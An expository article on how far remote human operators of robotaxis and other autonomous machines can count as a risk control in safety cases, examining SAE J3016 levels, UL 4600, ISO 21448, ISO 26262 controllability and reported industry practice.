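# Counting remote human operators as a risk control in safety cases for autonomous systems

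## Safety cases, remote operators and safety credit

A remote operator is a person away from a machine who can advise, supervise, stop or drive it. The seven US driverless-vehicle developers that Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026 all keep such people in control rooms. A developer can cite its remote operators as one reason that its machine is safe enough to use. Whether that is fair depends on what the operators can do from a distance and how quickly they can do it.

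The developers described their remote operators' work in replies to Markey, including Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written for the truck developer Aurora. The robotaxi developer Motional described a typical case. A car reaches a pick-up area where the traffic controls are unusual or something is blocking the lane. It stops, and its software sends a request to a control room in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan. A person there looks at the feeds from the car's exterior cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage. The software checks the surroundings again as the car is about to move off, and the car goes only if the way is clear. If the person can't solve the problem, the car stays put and Motional may send somebody out to it.

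The person in Las Vegas provides remote assistance, which means giving information or advice from afar to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, controls the steering and brakes throughout. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time.

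The car had already stopped before the remote operator got involved, so it isn't obvious whether the operator made anyone safer or just got the passengers moving sooner. Safety engineers have terms to distinguish these two effects.

### Hazards, mitigations and the safety case

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, even if it hasn't yet. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, partly because three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo stressed that the cars had hit nothing and injured nobody there, but the department still acted on the hazard (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

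Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a mitigation is any measure that lowers either one. Hazard lights on a stopped car make it less likely that another driver will hit it. A lower top speed makes most collisions less likely and less severe. A remote operator might also be a mitigation, but a safety case needs evidence that the operator lowers the likelihood or severity of harm.

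A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) and *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary for automated vehicles, both define it in nearly these words. The stated use and environment matter a good deal for remote operators, because an argument that holds for fifty cars and five operators in one city may well fail for five hundred cars and the same five operators, even if the software is unchanged.

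Safety cases spread through hazardous industries after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. They are now also used for automated vehicles, including under UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, as UL Standards & Engagement explained in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is also built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

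A safety case has a top-level claim that is too broad to test directly, so its writers break it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough for evidence to support. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also allows writers to start from the available evidence and build up to the top-level claim. Aurora begins with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads and splits it into five claims: the vehicle is proficient, it is fail-safe, it is resilient, the company resolves the safety problems it finds, and the enterprise as a whole is trustworthy. A remote operator would most naturally fit under the fail-safe claim, which concerns faults and failures.

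Here is a small invented example, for a car like Motional's:

- Claim: when a blocked lane stops the car on a city street, the chance that another vehicle runs into it is acceptably low.
- Argument: the car stops only where drivers behind can see it in good time, and a remote operator nearly always gets it out of the lane within two minutes, so other traffic is not exposed to it for long.
- Evidence: road and test-track data on where the car stops and from how far away drivers can see it; logs of the time from request to movement, including rush hours and network failures.

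A reviewer can challenge the evidence, the argument or the claim. The logs may come mostly from quiet nights. The argument may skip the cases that run past two minutes, which could be the ones on the worst roads. The claim may be too narrow, because it covers other vehicles hitting the car but not the car hitting a cyclist after bad advice from a remote operator.

### Safety credit, and three claims that get mixed up

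Safety credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to a particular measure. Engineers in process plants put a number on this kind of credit. In the example, the operator gets credit for shortening the time the car stands in the lane. A simple way to find out how much credit an argument gives the operator is to remove the operator from it and reassess the car's safety. The credit was zero if the car is just as safe. If the safety claim no longer holds, the argument depended on the operator, and the evidence about the operator has to be strong enough to support the claim.

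Some developers say they have designed their systems to need no safety credit for remote operators. Interiano wrote that a truck's safety should not be affected if no specialist answers its request, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, advises developers to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until sufficient evidence shows otherwise. These positions are compatible, but under MITRE's advice a developer that claims not to need the operator is making a safety claim, and must show that the truck does complete the manoeuvre without help.

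Much of the confusion about remote operators comes from sliding between three different claims.

The weakest claim a safety case can make about remote operators is that they exist. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. It also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme, separately from an audit of how it manages its safety case (Waymo, 2025). According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the auditors spent several days at one of the centres watching training and daily work, and checked whether the job was assistance and not driving. This is decent evidence that the workforce exists and is trained, but it doesn't show how many collisions the workforce prevents.

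Another claim is that the operator helps the trip continue. Motional's case supports this, as does a trend the company reported. About 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, but this share had fallen to about 6 percent by early 2026 because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles on their own. These figures show which situations the cars have difficulty handling, but a car that can't get around a parked van may not be in any danger.

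A remote operator earns safety credit by lowering the probability of harm. Showing this requires comparing how often harm occurs with the operator and how often it would occur without one. The rate with the operator has to include harm that the operator causes. For example, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an operator gave the car incorrect information.

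Helping a stopped car continue its trip can lower the probability of harm, depending on where it has stopped. A car in a live lane of a fast road is more likely to be hit the longer it stays there, so getting it moving is a mitigation. Tesla defends its use of remote driving, at no more than 10 mph, partly on the ground that staff can promptly move a car that is in a bad position. But if the car has already reached a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle is meant to reach when it can't or shouldn't continue, and is in a good spot, moving off puts it back into traffic. This benefits the passengers but, if anything, slightly raises the risk of a collision.

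Some research settles this point by assumption. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, mapped every state that a car and its remote operator can pass through in a day's service. They assumed that the car always reaches a suitable minimal risk condition safely. If an operator's attempt to find a way forward fails, the car in their diagram remains stopped. Under that assumption, an operator who steps in after the stop helps the car complete its trip but has hardly any harm left to prevent. Wolf and colleagues note that without the assumption, somebody would need an emergency stop that overrides the ADS.

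### What has to go right

Suppose that harm really is on its way and only a remote operator can prevent it. Six things then have to happen.

1. Somebody or something notices the problem. Usually that has to be the machine's own software, since Waymo's agents, for example, answer requests and do not watch cars continuously. A passenger may call for help, or a member of staff overseeing the fleet may spot odd behaviour. But if the software classifies a dangerous scene as an ordinary one and nobody else is looking, nothing further happens.
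2. A request goes out, early enough and with enough information about the scene. The developer has to choose a threshold. Waymo's cars send requests even in some situations that the ADS could handle, and the ADS resolves most of them before an agent has answered. A stricter threshold would spare the agents work and would presumably make some requests late.
3. The link works in both directions. Camera images have to reach the control room, and the answer has to get back to the machine.
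4. An operator is free. Waymo's figures come to roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, which can only work if few vehicles need help at the same moment.
5. The operator understands the scene and decides correctly. Agents at Waymo see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car's software has detected, and they can rewind the feeds to find out how the situation arose, as Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes.
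6. The machine acts on the decision in time. In remote assistance the ADS checks the advice first and can reject it. This check is a protection against bad advice, though it also means that good advice may go unused.

The chain fails if any step fails, so an operator who nearly always makes the right decision can still be a mediocre safeguard. If, for illustration, each of the six steps works in 95 percent of the cases in which the earlier steps have worked, the whole chain works in about 74 percent of cases (0.95⁶).

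The delays also add up, and their total must be shorter than the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which harm can be prevented. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second. Waymo puts the average time between a request and the advice at "a matter of seconds", and wrote that requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. A remote assistant cannot help if a child runs into the road. Remote assistance can only receive safety credit where danger develops slowly enough for the assistant to respond, such as when a car has stopped across a tram line and no tram is in sight yet.

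The consequences of an unanswered request also matter. If a car is parked safely at the kerb, its passenger will be late, but the car on the tram line could be in a collision. A log that counts both as "assistance not provided" would hide the only difference that matters in a safety case, which is the risk of collision.

### Remote operators in use in 2026

Most robotaxi companies now work the way Motional describes. Waymo, which served 15 US cities in November 2026, does not use remote drivers. Its specially trained staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, but as of February nobody had used it outside training. Waymo's remote staff also talk to passengers, arrange towing and deal with the police. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how an officer responding to a shooting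 needed a robotaxi out of the way. With Waymo on the line, the officer took nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

Sidewalk delivery robots depend on people more directly, since an operator can take over and steer. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, gathered recent company-reported figures. In Seoul, Baemin's robots covered 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention after two years of commercial service. One operator there now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in the United States, reported in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut interventions by a third.

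The Seoul percentage is a share of distance. The remaining 0.8 percent comes to 8 metres in every kilometre, about the width of a two-lane street. Interventions tend to cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles, according to Rojas, so those few metres may well account for much of the risk. The percentage doesn't show whether the operators reduce that risk or mostly free stuck robots.

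A remote pilot is normally in charge of a drone's flight, and automation takes over more of the work as it improves, so companies often ask how many aircraft one pilot can supervise. Developers of humanoid robots use remote operators to record demonstrations for training and to finish tasks that a robot can't yet do by itself. Stopping to wait for an operator's help works less well for both machines than for a car, because a hovering drone drains its battery and a two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stay upright.

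## Remote roles and the Level 4 fallback in SAE J3016

How much developers can claim for a road vehicle's remote operators in a safety case depends on what the vehicle must handle without them. Developers usually express this as a level of automation from 0 to 5, as defined in J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The April 2021 edition is still current, although ISO has marked its own version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

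### The driving task and its fallback

J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does in real time, which excludes choosing the destination but includes the following: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, recognising objects and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. An ADS performs the whole task, but at Levels 3 and 4 only within its operational design domain, the conditions its developer designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather.

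The fallback is the response when a fault prevents the ADS from driving reliably or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. This ability is separate from driving, so a system may drive well for months and still have no good way to handle a radar failure.

At Level 3, a human is responsible for the fallback. The ADS sends a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and a "fallback-ready user" takes over, either to drive on or to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition allows this user to be remote, provided that they can respond to requests and also notice obvious failures that trigger no request. One of J3016's examples is a blown tyre, which a person in the driver's seat feels as the car pulls to one side. A remote user can't feel this, so the developer would have to supply the cue in another way.

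At Level 4, the ADS performs the fallback itself and reaches a minimal risk condition without expecting any human to step in. Some Level 3 systems can do this some of the time. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave SAE magazine editors Brooke and Visnic the example of a car that can pull onto a shoulder but has nowhere to go on a bridge without one. That car is Level 3 because it can't guarantee that it will reach a minimal risk condition.

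This difference determines which claims a safety case can make about a remote operator. If a robotaxi needs a remote person for its fallback, even occasionally, it does not meet SAE International's definition of Level 4. A Level 4 car may let a remote driver perform the fallback, but it must be able to perform the fallback itself. Its safety case might credit the operator with slightly improving the fallback, but the argument must still hold when no operator is available.

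With remote fallback at Level 3, the operator is part of the main defence, so the safety case needs evidence for every step from the request to intervene to the operator's action. The operator may need to see the request, understand the scene and take control within five seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres.

### Assistance and driving

J3016's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving also applies to the fallback. An ADS that receives remote assistance still performs any fallback itself. A person who remotely performs even part of the driving task or the fallback in real time is a remote driver and can overrule the ADS. Assistance is also event-driven, beginning when the ADS meets a situation it can't manage.

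The definition of remote assistance also includes a purpose, "to facilitate trip continuation". Remote assistance as J3016 defines it is therefore a service for finishing trips, and providing it doesn't by itself earn a developer safety credit.

Wendling illustrated the two roles with a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a remote person steers the robotaxi around the car with a joystick, that is remote driving and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out, that is remote assistance and the vehicle is Level 4.

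The joystick half of this answer looks stricter than the text of J3016. In one of the document's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a campus develops a fault and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard. The vehicle remains Level 4 because it reached a minimal risk condition before anybody took over. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi that could safely wait behind the double-parked car might remain Level 4 even if a human steers it out. A safety case should therefore state who is driving at a given moment and, as a separate question, who has to perform the fallback.

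### Four acts near the boundary

**Answering a question.** In another J3016 example, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees on the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. J3016 classes this as assistance, even though recognising objects is part of the driving task and performing only part of that task can count as remote driving. The classification is reasonable because the car is standing still and the ADS still performs the driving task, using the assistant's answer as one input. It would be much harder to defend if the car were still rolling towards the bag and depended on the answer before it got there.

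J3016 also counts it as assistance when a human gives the vehicle a new path around roadworks. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four forms of assistance: correcting what the system perceives, planning a path jointly with it, setting waypoints and specifying a trajectory. Whether path advice works as assistance in practice depends on how much the ADS still decides. If the ADS followed the operator's path without checking it, the operator would in effect be steering a few seconds ahead. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a case in which the car did check, and delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

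Commanding a stop fits the definition of assistance badly, since a stop does not continue the trip. J3016 still provides for it. A Level 4 ADS goes to a minimal risk condition when a user asks, and a passenger may have an emergency lever. Motional's agents can likewise direct a car to stop near an emergency scene, with the ADS carrying out the manoeuvre. None of these people is driving. But J3016 also describes somebody who parks a car from outside by holding down a button on the key fob and lets go when a dog walks into the car's path. That person is a remote driver because they are responsible for watching for hazards such as the dog.

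So a stop command can come from a driver or a non-driver, depending on who is looking out for danger. If a safety case relies on an operator to stop the car whenever the ADS misses something, the operator is supervising, and J3016 has that role only at Levels 1 and 2. (A Level 4 prototype with a supervising test driver is still Level 4, because the level follows the intended product.)

Tesla's letter to Markey lists a command that moves a stopped car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Tesla's operators can also take direct control, but only from a standstill and only if the ADS grants access. Waymo's 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane uses fixed steering angles.

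J3016 has no minimum speed for driving, so Tesla's direct control is remote driving even at walking pace. The nudge and Waymo's tool are less clear. Waymo wrote that its agent "could prompt" the car to move, and that it has no remote drivers. That claim is defensible if the ADS checks for pedestrians and can refuse to go, but if the agent does the checking, the agent is driving. Neither company said in its letter who does the checking during these moves.

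### What a level can't prove

J3016 is a taxonomy and sets no safety requirements. A system that relies on a remote person for fallback is Level 3, but SAE International warns against calling it "unsafe" or "non-compliant" for that reason. A Level 3 robotaxi with alert remote drivers and good connections could be safer than a Level 4 one that tends to stop in bad places.

The manufacturer also assigns a system's level, based on what it designed the system to do. No set of tests can conclusively identify the level, and a system that falls short on the road does not automatically drop to a lower one. "Level 4" in a safety case is therefore a claim that the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition unaided throughout its design domain, and that claim still needs evidence. J3016 doesn't set a standard for the evidence, so a developer has to use another document, such as UL 4600. The roles J3016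 defines are technical and don't determine anyone's legal duties.

### The industry's definition and Koopman's six roles

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of developers within an SAE programme, has published more detailed guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a distance, without direct control of the vehicle. It gives examples of what might trigger a request and what data an assistant might need, and suggests training topics. Aurora says its operation conforms to this guidance, and Waymo's auditors used it as their benchmark.

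Its statement that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task) is contentious. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that developers use this line to claim that assistants have no safety responsibilities worth mentioning. Koopman objects that identifying an object or reading a traffic light is part of the driving task, and that some safety-critical work lies outside that task, such as checking whether anybody is trapped under a car after a crash.

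The sentence is sensible as a design rule that tells developers not to hand the driving to an assistant, but it would be false if read to mean that an assistant's mistakes can't hurt anyone. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote operator gave it a wrong answer.

Koopman also argues that a person who answers a vehicle's request shares responsibility for the outcome if the answer can change what the vehicle does, and that the request is pointless if no answer could change anything. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that a safety case can claim credit for the operator, since the answer may only get the car moving sooner. A safety case that claims no credit for remote assistants still has to account for the harm they might do.

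Koopman proposes six roles in place of the choice between assistant and driver. A person can perform each role on site or remotely. Koopman keeps the roles separate from the SAE levels, so the J3016 terms in the last column match them only roughly.

| Role | What the person does | Robotaxi example | Nearest J3016 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | Steers from a control room | Remote driver |
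| Supervisor | Watches the automation and intervenes without waiting for a request | Presses a stop button when the car misses a hazard | Driver supervising a Level 1 or 2 feature |
| Decision-maker | Answers or approves when the system asks | Judges whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus | Remote assistant |
| Responder | Handles a situation that the automation can't | Plans a way out for a stuck car, or deals with police after a crash | Remote assistant or fleet operations staff |
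| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | Waits in a pool for the next request | Remote fallback-ready user (Level 3 only) |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for use | Decides whether a car with a malfunction warning should end its trip | Fleet operations staff |

The difference between a supervisor and a decision-maker matters most for safety credit. A supervisor has to notice the problem, whereas a decision-maker waits for the system to recognise it. A safety case therefore can't credit a decision-maker, however skilled, with preventing harm from hazards that the ADS never recognises.

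Koopman's scheme also separates decisions, such as identifying an object as a bag, from responses to incidents, such as finding a way out for a stuck car. J3016 groups the two together. Responding to an incident requires open-ended problem-solving and begins only when the automation has no plans left. An operator may do both within ten minutes, but doing one well is weak evidence of doing the other well.

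### When the stop is the hazard

The case for leaving remote operators out of the Level 4 fallback assumes that a minimal risk condition is safe enough. J3016 doesn't guarantee this. Its definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but it doesn't specify by how much, and it allows the vehicle to stop in its current lane.

Bryant Walker Smith, in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, points out that this flexibility threatens the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given ADS can manage at the time, then any ADS that reliably stops meets the definition of Level 4, and Level 3 disappears. Smith would separate the *attainable* condition, the best that this ADS can do, from the *expected* one, which depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping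 in the lane may satisfy both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do, but by Smith's standard it has failed to reach the expected condition, because the car could physically have reached the shoulder.

When a Waymo agent uses the 2 mph tool to move a car onto the shoulder, the car may already have reached its minimal risk condition under J3016, in which case the agent only improves its position. Under Smith's proposal, if the ADS's limitations prevented the car from reaching the shoulder, the agent completes a fallback that the ADS could not. The physical risk is the same under either classification, and a safety case should credit the agent for however much of that risk the move removes, once there is evidence that the tool works outside training.

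*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because the risk that remains after the stop may still be unacceptable. It also identifies a gap in J3016. Suppose a car reaches roadworks outside its design domain and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't help, and the ADS is somewhere its developer never designed its fallback to work. In J3016's example of assistance, the roadworks are within the design domain, so this problem doesn't arise. Brettin and colleagues would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, which could include places outside its design domain.

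*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of public reports of bad stops, mostly from US cities. About ten robotaxis stopped at once in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach, a neighbourhood of narrow streets. In severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The table also includes the robotaxi that an officer had to move because it was blocking an ambulance during the response to a shooting. Tandon and colleagues conclude that vehicles need more human guidance, including remote guidance, and should not rely on stopping alone.

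The reports show that a stop can create danger for other people, including people nowhere near the car. They give weaker support for remote help as the remedy. The table doesn't count harmless stops for comparison, and it includes incidents of other kinds, such as a car that drove away from police. Tandon and colleagues also didn't test whether a remote person would have cleared the road in time. Robotaxi companies already had remote staff when some of these cars got stuck.

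It also matters whether the remote human drives the car or only advises it. Hans and Walter argue that remote driving suits roadworks and crash scenes better, because a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, whereas an assistant needs it to stop first. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. The claim about assistants is too sweeping, since Waymo's cars keep driving while they wait for advice. But assistance depends on a working ADS. After Smith's deer strike, an assistant could suggest a path to the shoulder, but the ADS could not check that it was clear. A remote driver might be able to drive the car there if enough cameras still worked. Otherwise the car would stay in the lane until somebody reached it in person.

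## What UL 4600 and ISO 21448 say about human operators

The current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), leaves most of what remote operators do outside its scope. The standard is still an obvious place for a developer to look for a way to credit its remote operators, since it lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must cover.

Much of UL 4600 consists of "prompt elements", topics that a developer has to consider in a safety case. The developer can exclude a topic from the operational design domain, but then has to argue that the exclusion is safe. In an example from UL (2023), a vehicle that isn't designed for snow may still encounter snow that nobody forecast. The developer could argue, without citing a remote operator, that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is rare enough locally for the added risk from these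 stops to be acceptable.

### What the scope clauses leave out

Clause 1.2 of UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision and that nobody needs to intervene in the driving task or other normal operations. Clause 1.4 excludes the extent to which people reduce or add risk by driving or supervising the vehicle. In a longer list of exclusions, UL rules out safety credit for human contributions to the dynamic driving task, such as those of human teleoperators.

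Remote drivers are outside the scope of UL 4600, but a developer may still employ them and argue in its safety case that they lower risk. Because UL 4600 has no criteria for judging that argument, conformance with the standard can't support it.

Under Clause 1.3, the "item" that a safety case covers can include services, infrastructure and support processes as well as the vehicle. UL mentions a cloud-based route planner as an example. By the same reasoning, the software that passes a car's requests to a control room is part of the item if safety depends on it. The developer then has to account for that software's failures, but still gets no credit for the human operators.

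For a **remote driver**, UL 4600 covers whether the vehicle sends out its data properly and responds properly to commands, but not whether the person then drives safely. UL's example is a vehicle that should give a human driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. Giving less warning is a problem under UL 4600, but whether ten seconds is long enough for a person to take over safely is a question for some other standard.

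The same boundary applies to a remote supervisor, because Clause 1.4 specifically excludes taking responsibility for monitoring the system. If a safety case depends on a supervisor pressing a stop button whenever the ADS misses a pedestrian, an assessor using UL 4600 could check that the button stops the car but would have no criteria for deciding whether the supervisor will press it in time.

An **assistant who only answers questions** is harder to classify, because the classification depends on whether an answer contributes to the driving task. Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, argues that reading a traffic light does. If so, the answer earns no credit under UL 4600. Developers that follow the AVSC guidance hold that answers don't contribute to the driving task, which makes assistance a non-driving role. UL 4600 does let a safety case identify what people in such roles contribute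 to safety, but under the AVSC guidance assistants perform no safety-critical functions, so there is nothing to credit. To claim credit for a correct answer, a developer would have to give up part of the industry's position.

Remote operators' tasks that are further from driving, such as sending a recovery crew or calling the fire service, are better candidates for risk controls. A safety case can identify these tasks as contributing to safety, but UL 4600 doesn't specify how to ensure that people do them well. Training alone isn't enough to show that they will, because a qualification counts only as far as it gives objective evidence of what a person can do.

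It's harder to leave out the harm that an assistant might cause, because the vehicle's response to a wrong answer is in scope however the assistant is classified. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 ties acceptability to the item's overall risk, and that prompt element 6.1.1.3.a highly recommends adding the individual risks together. The total should therefore include the risk from an assistant's wrong answers.

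UL (2019) released the December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 free for personal use, and most of it matches the first edition. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on safety cases, on assessment, and on faults, hazards and risks, which a developer would rely on when arguing about a human's contribution. The draft can suggest questions to ask about remote operators, but a developer shouldn't cite a prompt element from it as a current requirement without finding the same text in the 2023 edition.

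### Hazards without a fault

A UL 4600 safety case can draw on conformance with other standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, because its specification has a gap or its technology performs too poorly.

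A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that exposes such a weakness. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, use the example of plates of ice on top of a truck. All the parts of the car behind are working, but its sensors can barely see the ice, so it doesn't drop back. If the ice then falls, the car may also lack an adequate evasive manoeuvre.

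ISO 21448 explicitly covers operation or assistance by a remote user when it can lead to hazards, so the operator counts as a possible source of danger even when the link is good and every computer is working. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes a Waymo robotaxi that went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell, presumably while reacting to the car, though no injuries were reported. Analysts applying ISO 21448 could look for conditions that might lead an operator to misread a light, such as glare in the camera image, and for the weakness that let the mistake affect the car's driving, perhaps a poor display or an ADS that didn't check the command.

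Reasonably foreseeable misuse is in scope too, but deliberate acts that clearly violate the system's intended use are not. An operator could foreseeably get into the habit of approving a car's plans without looking at the video, especially if the plans are nearly always right.

ISO 21448 also lists "handing over authority" among the measures for making a system safer, alongside modifying the system and restricting its functions. So a developer might have a person decide what to do when the system can't read a traffic light, but would then have to analyse the hazards that person introduces.

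To evaluate a hazard, analysts use three ratings from ISO 26262: severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (how well people can still avoid the harm). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for this analysis, notes that other road users often have limited control over what a driverless car does to them. It also shows how to set a numerical limit on dangerous behaviour:

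P(behaviour and conditions) = P(behaviour | conditions) × P(conditions)

The conditions here are those in which the behaviour could cause a crash. Suppose that once in 10,000 trips, a robotaxi meets a red light it can't read while cross traffic is coming, and that it wrongly drives on in one of every 500 such cases. That makes one dangerous crossing in 5 million trips. Better remote assistants could reduce the one-in-500 error rate, but not how often robotaxis meet unreadable lights.

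### Does controllability transfer to a remote person?

The ISO 26262 rating accounts for human reactions through controllability. Putze and colleagues quote its definition as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with support from external measures. According to a note, these persons can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. Controllability is rated from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

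The controllability rating affects how carefully a company must engineer the vehicle. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a hazardous event with the highest ratings for severity (S3), exposure (E4) and controllability (C3) scores 10 and receives ASIL D, the standard's strictest integrity level. If the controllability rating falls to C2, the event drops to ASIL C. A developer that used its remote operators to justify C2 would therefore also loosen the requirements on the vehicle's own hardware and software. According to the same paper, most events at Level 3 and above are expected to be rated C3, since the person in the car may not be able to drive at all.

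The definition doesn't clearly exclude a remote operator. Its note gives examples of who can be involved, and a developer might describe its control room as an external measure. ISO's newer specification for automated driving treats people who operate an ADS remotely as "adjacent to the road" when defining human roles.

The controllability thresholds are a bigger obstacle. ISO 26262's guidance assigns C2 when between 90 and 99 percent of drivers or other traffic participants can avoid the harm, and C3 when fewer than 90 percent can. A driver in the car is already at the controls, but a remote operator can avoid the harm only if all six steps in the chain work. In the earlier illustration, where each step worked 95 percent of the time, the whole chain worked about 74 percent of the time, which is a C3, the same rating as having no operator. To reach 90 percent, each step would have to work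 about 98.3 percent of the time, and all six would have to finish before the harm occurs.

The two percentages also measure different things. The ISO 26262 figure mainly reflects differences in what people can do. A rating based on people's abilities would miss cases where a capable remote operator cannot help because the network is down.

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue that controllability ratings can't apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. They propose measuring "transferability" instead, which is how reliably the vehicle hands control to its own fallback system and reaches a minimal risk condition in time. Its four classes range from T0 (seamless transfer) to T3 (no workable fallback). Developers would record the conditions, the fault, the delays and where the vehicle stopped, then assign a class based on the lower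 end of the confidence interval for the success rate.

They would also compare the class the fallback was designed for with the class the evidence supports in a particular setting. A truck designed for T1 might manage only T2 where the shoulder is blocked. If the gap is one class, the developer has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict the design domain. If the gap is two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the developer changes the design or the design domain.

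This proposal, from a team based largely at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, doesn't include a remote human, but its method would suit one. If operators resolve 95 out of 100 test cases in time, the observed success rate is 95 percent, but the lower confidence bound is only about 90 percent (at 95 percent confidence, assuming independent cases). A developer could report that lower bound for each type of road and network condition. The C ratings themselves shouldn't be applied to remote operators, because they are based on the assumption that somebody is there to react.

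### ISO/TS 5083 and ISO 7856

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the specification as extending ISO 26262's principles to vehicles whose driver is no longer the fallback. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025.

Its definition of a minimal risk condition is stricter than J3016's, because a note adds that the term includes avoiding unreasonable risk. A car that stops in a fast lane and is likely to be hit there would probably not meet that definition, even if the stop is stable. That would make it harder for a developer to describe the car as already safe and the remote operator as a convenience.

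ISO/TS 5083 also has clauses on the assumptions a developer makes about things outside the ADS, such as the organisation of a robotaxi service, and on verifying those assumptions. "An operator answers within 30 seconds" would fit here as an assumption that needs its own evidence. The developer couldn't count it as part of the system's availability, because ISO defines availability without human factors.

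The specification has no obvious category for remote assistants. Its users are drivers, passengers or fallback-ready users, and someone who only gives advice from a control room is none of these. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using UL 4600 for the structure of claims and evidence together with ISO/TS 5083 for the approach to design and testing. Even together, the two documents don't give a developer a ready-made way to assess the remote assistant.

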